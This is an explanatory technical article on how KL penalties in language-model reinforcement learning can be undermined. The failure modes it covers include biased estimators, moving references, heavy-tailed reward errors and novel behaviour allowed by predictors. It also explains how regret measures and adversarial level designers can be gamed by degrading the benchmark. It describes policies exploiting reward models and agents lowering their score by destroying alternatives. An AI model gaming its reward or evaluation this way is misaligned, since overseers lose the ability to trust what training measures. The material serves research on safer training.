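Yes, it can. Training programs estimate KL divergence from the tokens a model samples. If the sampling settings exclude some tokens, the estimate can fall below zero while the real divergence grows, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the model's reward. Measured KL can also fall when training updates the reference model to follow the policy. Even an exact KL penalty offers limited protection, because it measures how unusual the model's answers have become rather than how bad they are.

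### Why training subtracts KL

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its training library, TRL, warns of models that fill their text with exclamation marks or emojis because the reward model scores it highly. Subtracting β times the KL divergence penalizes such answers if the reference model would rarely write them.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximises this objective. This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β therefore allows a larger shift from the reference. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and they earn rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the better answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so its probability is 88 percent.

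Calculating the KL divergence exactly for whole answers would require summing over every answer the model could write, so programs estimate it token by token from sampled answers.

### Three estimates from one token

Let p be the policy's probability for a sampled token and q the reference model's. Most programs use one of three estimates that John Schulman described in a blog post:

K1 = log(p/q)

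K2 = ½ (log(p/q))²

K3 = q/p − 1 + log(p/q)

Suppose only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Reference (q) | Policy (p) | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| Average over the policy's tokens | | | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.167 |

K1 is negative for token A because the policy gives A less probability than the reference model does. But the average of K1 over the policy's distribution is the true KL divergence, which can't be negative. Since log x is never larger than x − 1, K1 = log(p/q) is at least 1 − q/p. The average of q/p over the same distribution is the sum of q over every token the policy can produce, which is at most 1, so the average of K1 is at least 0.

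K3 adds q/p − 1 to K1. This term averages zero if the policy can produce every token, so K3 then has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2 is never negative either, but its average is wrong, in this case 0.214 instead of 0.167.

*MDPO* (2025), a paper on training a different kind of language model, warns that K1 may reward a model for "negative divergences". When tokens are sampled from the policy itself, the negative values correctly offset the positive ones. If K1 is part of the reward, they also encourage the policy to use token A more often, as the reference model does.

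### How drift earns a bonus

The proof that the average can't be negative assumes that the program samples tokens with the policy's own probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token instead, it produces only token A, and K1 is −0.405 every time, while the true KL is still 0.167. If this happened at each position of a 500-token answer, with β = 0.05, the penalty term would add about 10 points to the reward, while a correct answer often earns only 1.

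If the policy drifts further, to probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the true KL rises to 0.232 and the measured value falls to −0.568. The model still outputs token A every time, so the change doesn't show in its text.

The effect on training depends on how the program uses the estimate. If it subtracts K1 from the reward, a negative reading becomes a bonus that makes the sampled token more likely, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model at that position. But the bonus also reinforces earlier tokens that led to positions with negative readings, and it favours long answers because each extra token adds to it. If the program instead differentiates K1 as part of its loss, the quantity it minimises, each update directly lowers the probability of token A. The policy then moves away from the reference model for as long as A remains the most likely token.

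Using K3 removes the bonus, but its estimate here would be 0.095, still well below the true value. A more complete fix is to sum the divergence over every possible next token at each position, which gives 0.167 whichever token the program picks. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses sums of this kind to estimate the divergence and its gradient without bias. This takes more memory, because modern models choose among more than 100,000 tokens.

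### TRL's warnings

Hugging Face's FAQ, in a copy from July 2024, warns that a model may find it much easier to exploit negative KL than to learn the task. It gives no figures for how often this happens. A thread on the company's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes another version of the same warning. Between them they list three causes:

- **Top-k sampling.** The program samples only from the k most likely tokens. The policy can spread probability to tokens outside this group, which lowers its probability for the tokens that the program does sample. The example with token A is the case k = 1.
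- **Minimum length.** The program ignores the token that ends an answer until the answer is long enough. Suppose the policy raises that token's probability from the reference model's 10 percent to 90 percent. All other tokens then have about a ninth of their former probability, and each one reads −2.2. The forum thread quotes this explanation, while the 2024 copy swaps high and low, which would make the readings positive.
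- **Padding.** When a program writes several answers at once, it fills out the finished ones with padding tokens until the longest is done. Unless the program excludes the padding from its calculation, the model can lower measured KL by making padding tokens improbable.

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length, and reports that this usually avoids the problem.

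Hugging Face's more recent page, *PPO Trainer*, has no such warning. It also lists no option for top-k sampling or a minimum length, so people who use the standard trainer are less likely to meet the first two causes. Anyone who writes their own sampling code can still run into all three, because the problem comes from the arithmetic, not from one version of TRL. The trainer does have a temperature setting, and its default of 0.7 makes likely tokens more likely. If a program sampled at 0.7 but calculated probabilities at 1, the three-token example would give 0.139 instead of 0.167. Using the same temperature for both avoids the mismatch.

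Negative readings can also weaken the penalty. As Lambert explains, the first system to train language models on human feedback adjusted β by up to 2 percent per update, raising it when measured KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below. If measured KL stayed negative for 100 updates, β would fall to about 13 percent of its starting value. TRL had a similar controller but has removed it, and most developers now fix β or leave the penalty out.

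### In the reward or in the loss

Even when outputs are sampled correctly, an unbiased KL estimate can move the weights in the wrong direction. The gradient of J = G − λB has one term that makes high-scoring outputs more likely and another that changes B directly through the weights. A program keeps only the first term if it puts the KL estimate in the reward, where it treats the estimate as a constant, and only the second if it puts the estimate in the loss.

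Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and found the problem in several popular training libraries, including TRL. For K1, the second term averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient when used in the reward but only noise when used in the loss. In a test with 100 possible outputs, minimising K1 as a loss made the true KL rise, probably because the noise moved the weights at random.

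The loss version of K3 lowers a different quantity, the forward KL, which is the average of log(q/p) over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. This also pulls the policy toward the reference model, but with a different balance between reward and drift. K2 gives a wrong value for the KL, but its loss version gives the correct gradient for a single token. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses this property to build a new training loss.

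K3 in the reward is the most dangerous combination. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and the policy has drifted to 90 and 10 percent:

| Token | Reference | Policy | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| Rare | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.609 | 2.391 |

Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the rare token a bonus, so training makes it more common again. Subtracting K3 gives the rare token a much larger penalty than the common token, so training makes it even rarer. Both columns have the same average, 0.368, so a developer who watched only that number would see no difference at first.

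### Which runs collapsed

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these combinations on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

| Estimate | Placement | Correct gradient on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable in some runs |
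| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β, on both models |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper contradicts itself about whether it was stable at 0.1. The stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected if the noise averages out.

K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions it hadn't trained on. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

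Shah and colleagues also put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term and gives the correct gradient. With Qwen, this did better on every test than putting K3 in the loss alone. Since both setups used the same estimate, this is good evidence that the missing term caused at least part of the trouble.

In a separate set of runs, the model that generated the answers was several updates older than the one being trained. Training Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle this way was unstable without a KL penalty. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it, but using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward did not. When the current model generated the answers, the best results on a code-reasoning task came from training without a penalty.

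TRL's trainer puts KL in the reward and uses K1 by default. It also offers K3, which Hugging Face, quoting Schulman, says appears to be "a strictly better estimator". K3 is better for estimating the value of KL but not its gradient, and a user who switches to it gets K3 in the reward, the combination that collapsed in all of these runs.

### Why K1 in the reward collapsed under GRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. With KL in the reward, training collapsed on all three of their models, Qwen3 versions with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

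This is probably because they used standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while Shah and colleagues used methods that don't. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and their summed K1 values are 8, 10, 10 and 12. Without KL in the reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. With KL in the reward, the rewards differ only in the penalty, which is β times each value, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether β is 1 or 0.0001, so even small differences in estimated KL produce a full-sized update.

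Yao and colleagues instead calculate the advantages from the task reward alone and subtract the KL afterwards. Each token's penalty covers the K1 values from that token to the end of the answer, because an early token influences everything that follows. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.9 percent of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 51.3 percent with KL in the loss and 53.1 percent without KL. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with the new method (41.1 percent) than with KL in the loss (46.5 percent).

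Zhang and Ba (2026) argue in *EMA Policy Gradient* that, in long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards, the loss should penalise each token only for its own divergence, not for the divergence of later tokens. They compared GRPO with WARP, a method that penalises the divergence of the whole answer, on a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent and WARP 10.6 percent.

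Whichever of these objectives is used, its gradient must be correct. Zhang and Ba correct K3 in the loss by multiplying it by the token's probability divided by a copy of that probability treated as a constant. This ratio always equals 1, so K3's value doesn't change, but the ratio's gradient supplies the missing term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) makes a similar correction using the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled.

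Zhang and Ba also calculate the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from a sample. Without a correction term, this method pushes probability from the likely tokens to the others, much as in the example with token A. In one version they kept this push to make the model explore more, and average accuracy on the search tasks rose from 36.4 to 42.5 percent. So the kind of push that undermines a penalty can help when a developer adds it deliberately and controls its size.

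### When the reference model moves

Some methods update the reference model from the policy during training. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, but the policy can still end up far from the original reference model.

Measured KL can fall without the policy moving back if the reference model is periodically replaced with a copy of the current policy. Each replacement resets measured KL to zero. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance. If a policy keeps moving in the same direction and reaches a KL of 0.1 before each of ten resets, it ends up about ten times as far from the original model as it moved between resets. Its KL from the original is then about 10, although measured KL never exceeded 0.1.

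The reference model can instead be a lagged average of the policy's weights, as RLP does for its no-think copy. Suppose the reference model moves 1 percent of the way toward the policy after each update. If the policy moves a steady distance v per update, the reference model settles 100v behind it. Measured KL then stays level while the policy keeps moving further from where it started. If the policy slows to half its speed, measured KL falls to about a quarter, even though the policy is still moving away.

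Developers accept this because a fixed reference can hold back learning. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for so long that the KL term began to dominate the loss and updates became small, so they periodically reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues also mention earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without KL.

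When Zhang and Ba replaced GRPO's fixed reference with an averaged one, average accuracy on the search tasks rose from 31.2 to 34.8 percent. They still needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights. A moving reference can therefore keep training stable. But the rewards in these experiments came from checking answers, so the results don't show whether a moving reference also stops a policy from exploiting a flawed reward model. That protection depends on the policy staying close to a model from before the exploitation began, and a reference that follows the policy eventually learns the exploit too.

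*Elastic Reset* (2023), by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues, moves the policy instead of the reference. It periodically resets the policy to an average of its recent weights, then resets that average to the original model. The researchers report higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. A developer who uses a moving reference can still detect drift by separately logging the KL from the original model.

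### Cheap exploits and heavy-tailed errors

Even if the program measures KL exactly, from a fixed reference model, the penalty for an exploit depends only on how rarely the reference model would produce it. If the reference model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, a policy that always uses it has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9. With TRL's default β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, so an exploit that raises the reward by 1 still raises the objective by 0.65.

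In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how much the KL penalty helps. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. The penalty didn't improve a policy's score from the large model at a given KL. Its effect was similar to stopping training early.

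*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more extreme problem. It treats the reward as true value plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, a policy can achieve any average reward with arbitrarily little KL, while its answers are on average no better than the reference model's.

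For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The reference model then writes an answer with an error of at least a million once in 10¹² attempts. A policy that writes such answers once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 100. Its KL is

0.0001 × log(0.0001/10⁻¹²) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0017

At β = 0.05 the penalty is less than 0.0001. The other 9,999 answers are no better than before, so almost the entire gain is error. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average error by 100 would require a KL of nearly 100. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy can reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty is relaxed.

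They then searched for high-scoring answers to several open reward models and found results consistent with light tails. Ordinary training would also be very unlikely to find an answer that the reference model writes once in a trillion attempts. A reward that is always between 0 and 1, such as a correctness check, has no tail. The theorem therefore shows what a KL penalty can't guarantee, but it doesn't explain how current models fail. Exploits that add little KL are still possible with any of these rewards.

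Other measures of divergence penalise rare answers more heavily. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence for learning from a fixed set of human preferences, and prove that it limits overoptimization better than KL does. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (p/q)² over the reference model's outputs, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example it is about 10,000, while the KL is 0.0017. But a chi-squared penalty can also fail if the errors have infinite variance. For example, if the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, a policy that aimed for errors above 10¹² could gain 100 at a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.01.

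### References that allow for novel behaviour

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the reference model can be the weak point. Developers want a policy to behave as a trusted person would, but they compare it with a model that only predicts what such a person would do. A good predictor has to allow for behaviour it has never seen, so in an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out that the person would start doing something strange.

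The argument relies on how an ideal Bayesian predictor learns. The predictor holds many hypotheses about the person and gives more weight to those that fit what has happened so far. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person will reply to everything with the same word from now on. If a policy replies this way, the predictor gives the first few repetitions low probability, so they add to the KL. The hypothesis soon gains so much weight that further repetitions are expected and add almost nothing. The total KL is at most log 1,000,000, or 13.8, however long the conversation lasts.

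At β = 0.05, that is a one-time penalty of 0.69. If the strange behaviour earns 0.01 more per token, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 69 tokens. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that once something unprecedented has happened, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while its KL from the predictor stays below a limit. That limit depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward-seeking behaviour are to describe, not on how harmful the behaviour is. An agent could also cause a simple unprecedented event itself.

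A reference model trained on more human behaviour would face fewer truly new situations, but Cohen and colleagues expect simple unprecedented events to remain available. Their proof concerns ideal predictors and very capable agents. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found behaviour that made the theory plausible in practice, but they say current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly.

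Their proposed repair is a more cautious reference that would allow an action only if every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person allows it, and would ask for help when the hypotheses disagree. In the example, most hypotheses make endless repetition very unlikely, so the reference wouldn't allow it just because one hypothesis predicts it. The proposal is still theoretical, since no one can list and compare all the plausible hypotheses about a person.

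### Training without the penalty

Several developers have since dropped the KL penalty. Lambert's examples are GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, Chinese language models that can work as agents. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to 0. Their main difficulty was that the policy being trained drifted from the slightly different one that generated its data. The KL penalty doesn't address this drift because it compares the policy with the original model.

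Lambert argues that rewards based on checking answers are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, so the KL penalty is less needed. This is true only to the extent that the checks are reliable. A program that hides its running time from a faulty timer passes the check, and a KL penalty would discourage the model from writing such programs only if the reference model rarely wrote them.

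KL does seem to be a good measure of one kind of harm. Training a model on a new task can make it forget how to do old ones. In *RL's Razor* (2026), which Lambert discusses, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to pick solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it learns from the model's own answers.

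## Can regret fall because the better alternative was destroyed?

Yes. Regret is what the best alternative would have earned minus what the agent earned, so it falls when the agent does better and also when the alternative gets worse. Under some definitions, the alternative's earnings are calculated in a world that the agent's own choices have already damaged. Under one of these, a player can earn about a third of what was available in a repeated game and still get a perfect score. Most of the evidence consists of mathematical results about the measures. Researchers use regret mainly to judge learning algorithms, though some also use it to choose training environments.

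### External regret and policy regret

In a fixed environment the benchmark is a constant, so an agent can lower its regret only by earning more reward. When a rival, a market or a user responds to what the agent does, the agent can also lower its regret by making the better alternative worse.

Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be a player's payoff in round t, which may depend on all the player's actions so far because the opponent has seen them. Two definitions of regret over T rounds are

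external regret = maxₐ Σ [u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

policy regret = maxₐ Σ [u_t(a, …, a) − u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

External regret and policy regret both compare the player with someone who repeats a single action a. External regret holds the opponent's responses fixed and changes only the player's current action to a. Policy regret uses the responses the opponent would have given if the player had played a all along. The two are equal if the player's actions don't affect the opponent, as when the opponent is the weather.

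Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term policy regret. They object that external regret relies on an impossible scenario in which the opponent reacts to the player's real moves while the player secretly makes different ones. They also note that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

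### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move.

A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total. A player who always cooperates gets 300.

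| Player | Earned | Best fixed action against the same moves | External regret | Best fixed action if tit-for-tat responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The defector has no external regret because tit-for-tat defected in 99 rounds, and cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3. The cooperator has a large external regret because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, although tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector.

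If G is earnings and B is the benchmark, the exploitation condition applies with λ = 1. Switching from cooperation to defection lowers earnings by 196 and the benchmark by 396, so the score improves by 200 even though the player loses almost two thirds of its income.

This affects real algorithms, even those not designed to lower the benchmark. Defecting scores at least 1 more than cooperating against any given move by tit-for-tat, so each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to the regret measured against constant defection. An algorithm with low external regret must therefore defect nearly all the time.

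One example is EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, in which a player sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Arora, Dekel and Tewari give its external regret as at most √(7Tk log k) for k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. With two actions, a million rounds and payoffs up to 5, this bound is about 15,600 points. So on average, EXP3 cooperates in fewer than 2 percent of rounds and earns little more than 1 point per round, when 3 was available.

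### Opponents with short memories

Measuring policy regret removes the false benchmark, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Sublinear regret, the usual goal, means that the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The opponent looks up which action the player is most likely to choose first. If the player starts with that action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. A player who chooses at random between two actions in the first round expects to lose 49.5 over 100 rounds, while someone who always played the action the opponent wasn't watching for would have lost nothing. External regret is zero, because after the first round every action leads to the same loss.

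If the opponent remembers only the last m moves, the player can recover from a bad start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method takes an ordinary algorithm and makes it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, then shows it only the average result. The opponent's memory of the previous batch affects at most the first m rounds. If R(J) is the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds, the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

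τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the regret caused by the opponent's memory but leave fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3).

When EXP3 plays against tit-for-tat in batches of 100 rounds, its average payoff per round is 2.97 to 3 for cooperating and 1 to 1.04 for defecting. Over a million rounds, the same bound that forced it to defect now limits it to about 800 defecting batches out of 10,000.

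### Where the two measures conflict

A player with low policy regret can have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like a stricter version of external regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some opponents, no player can keep both low. In their example, a player that has just played the same action twice earns 0.5 for playing it again and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0.

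Repeating one action for 100 rounds earns about 50. External regret is also about 50 because, given that history, a different action would have earned 1 in each round. Alternating between two actions earns almost nothing, but external regret is close to zero because every action earns 0 after an alternating history.

With these exact payoffs, a player can still do well on both measures by playing each action twice in a row, which also averages 0.5. Lowering the payoff for a departure from 1 to 0.8 prevents this, since the pattern then averages 0.4.

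Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such opponents are unlikely in practice, because real rivals pursue their own interests. They proved that two players both have low policy regret if they both use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves barely changes what it does next. EXP3 is stable, but tit-for-tat isn't, because a single move reverses its response, so the theorem doesn't cover the example above.

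Low policy regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In this theorem the benchmark changes only a player's last few moves. Two stable algorithms can settle into defecting against each other, and neither has much policy regret because a few cooperative moves wouldn't have changed the other's behaviour.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) criticises the stability assumption for this reason. Their own measure, repeated policy regret, compares a player with strategies that may change over time and respond to past moves. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players who minimise external regret get 0.2 each per round. Two players using tit-for-tat get 0.6 each and have low repeated policy regret, although their external regret grows with every round.

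Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues also report experiments in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each can settle for smaller prey alone. Minimising the new measure could lead to more cooperation and higher payoffs. These are small games with few actions, but the results show that the choice of benchmark can change what learning algorithms do.

### Games with many steps

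In a Markov game, both players' actions also change the situation they face next. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) give the example of a government that learns to set taxes while its citizens respond, perhaps by moving to places with lower rates. Judging a new tax rate by where people live under the old one would involve the same kind of mistake as external regret.

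They proved that policy regret again grows in proportion to the number of episodes if the opponent has unlimited memory. Unlike in the bandit case, limiting the opponent to a short memory isn't enough to make learning efficient. Even if the opponent always follows the same response rule, the learner may have to try almost every policy, because the opponent's response to one policy may be no help in predicting its response to another. With two actions, four states and five steps per episode, there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million.

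Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret can then grow as √T. For a million episodes, that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3), ignoring constants that can be large.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to learners that see only part of the situation. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes, and drops it early if the data contradict the model behind it. Policy regret grows as √T, and Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate. The guarantee again requires the opponent to respond smoothly, and the opponent's memory must be short or fade quickly.

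### One press of a button

An agent can also lower its benchmark without an opponent. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per step until it presses a button that permanently ends all rewards. Regret measured from the start includes all the reward it lost. Other measures compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state, which after the press is zero reward, so they add no regret from then on.

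Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, counts the steps at which an agent isn't close to optimal. A step counts if the agent's expected future reward is lower than that of the best policy from the same position by more than a set tolerance. The table shows the results over 1,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum.

| Behaviour | Reward | Regret from the start | Steps charged |
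|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Never presses, but misses every second reward | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Presses at step 500 | 499 | 501 | 22 |
| Presses at step 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The worst agent incurs regret on a single step, while one that wastes half its rewards but does no lasting damage incurs it on all 1,000. Pressing later results in more regret because the agent's future reward already includes the coming press, so the measure also counts regret on the 21 steps before it.

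Kakade calls the criterion "somewhat self-referential", because the agent's own behaviour produces the path on which it is judged. It was designed to measure how much time an agent spends exploring, and Kakade proved that a suitable algorithm keeps this time below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. Kakade also argues that an agent that can't start again in an unknown world can't be expected to find the best plan for its whole life. The count is a reasonable measure of wasted exploration, but a poor measure of how much reward an agent lost if some mistakes are permanent.

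### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that a standard of this type can lead to disaster. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

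They proved that in a dangerous environment such an agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach the situations that could destroy it. For an advanced agent, this would be a large loss of ability.

The proof starts from the fact that an agent can never rule out getting maximum reward forever by trying something once more. Some possible environment works that way and matches everything the agent has seen so far. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying every course of action, including the dangerous ones. If each dangerous attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 percent.

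The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to asymptotically optimal agents. A capable agent that maximises its expected reward under its current beliefs may not be one, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran three asymptotically optimal agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave rewards, while about a fifth held traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The agents explored until they fell into the traps, which they did by accident and not to improve a regret score. They were small planners that updated explicit probabilities for what each square contained, not neural networks. The experiment therefore confirms the danger of asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't show a trained agent learning to destroy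 its own benchmark.

### A benchmark fixed at the start

The simplest way to fix the measure is to start the agent and the benchmark in the same state and let them follow separate paths. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) define regret this way in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They criticise measures that excuse an agent's earlier errors, because under those measures an agent that has entered a state of permanently low reward counts as successful.

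Someone still has to work out what the benchmark would have earned. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) does this for machines that follow known linear equations. Its method records outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and simulates each alternative policy from the same start with the same disturbances. That wouldn't work for an opponent whose reactions are unknown. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) studies systems that adapt by changing text or weights. One of its theorems assumes that after each episode the learner finds out what every policy would have scored, including those it didn't run.

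A fair benchmark also doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve low regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two unknown actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no further information can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can't make up the loss.

### Resets and mentors

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent periodically returns to its starting state. If the world with the button reset every 10 steps, a press would reduce the agent's reward by at most 10, and the agent could apply what it learned to the next episode. This assumption can hold in a simulator but not for a self-driving car, which can't undo a crash.

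Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, want the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's. A low average isn't enough, because one fatal mistake in a million steps barely affects it. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

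The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. It asks the mentor only when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. As runs get longer, its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.

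The agent may still need a lot of help. The bound on the number of questions it asks grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

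Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploring to a mentor and asks for its help more often when it expects to learn more. In the grid, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three other agents. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still enter a trap if it acts on its own after drawing the wrong conclusions from what it has seen.

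## What happens when one model is paid for another's failure?

A model that earns reward whenever another model fails can earn it by setting impossible tasks. In simulated mazes, adding a second learner's score to the reward removes that incentive, but how well this works depends on how capable the second learner is. Language models that write their own training problems have the same weakness. In one set of experiments on such models, filtering out broken problems mattered more than the choice of reward.

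### An adversary that builds levels

Developers often train an agent on many versions of a simulated environment, called levels. Random levels are easy to produce but seldom contain the hard cases. For example, randomly scattered walls rarely form a maze. Developers can instead train an adversary to build the levels. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the adversary places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a grid with 169 free tiles.

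The simplest reward for the adversary is minus the learner's score. The learner then practises on whatever it does worst. But the adversary can always bring that score to zero by walling off the goal, and then the learner gains nothing from trying to reach it.

PAIRED adds a second learner, the antagonist, which attempts the same level. The adversary earns

antagonist's best score − learner's average score

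over several attempts by each, as an estimate of the learner's regret. Suppose the adversary can build three mazes:

| Maze | Learner's average | Antagonist's best | Reward for failure alone | PAIRED's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Solvable but unsolved | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

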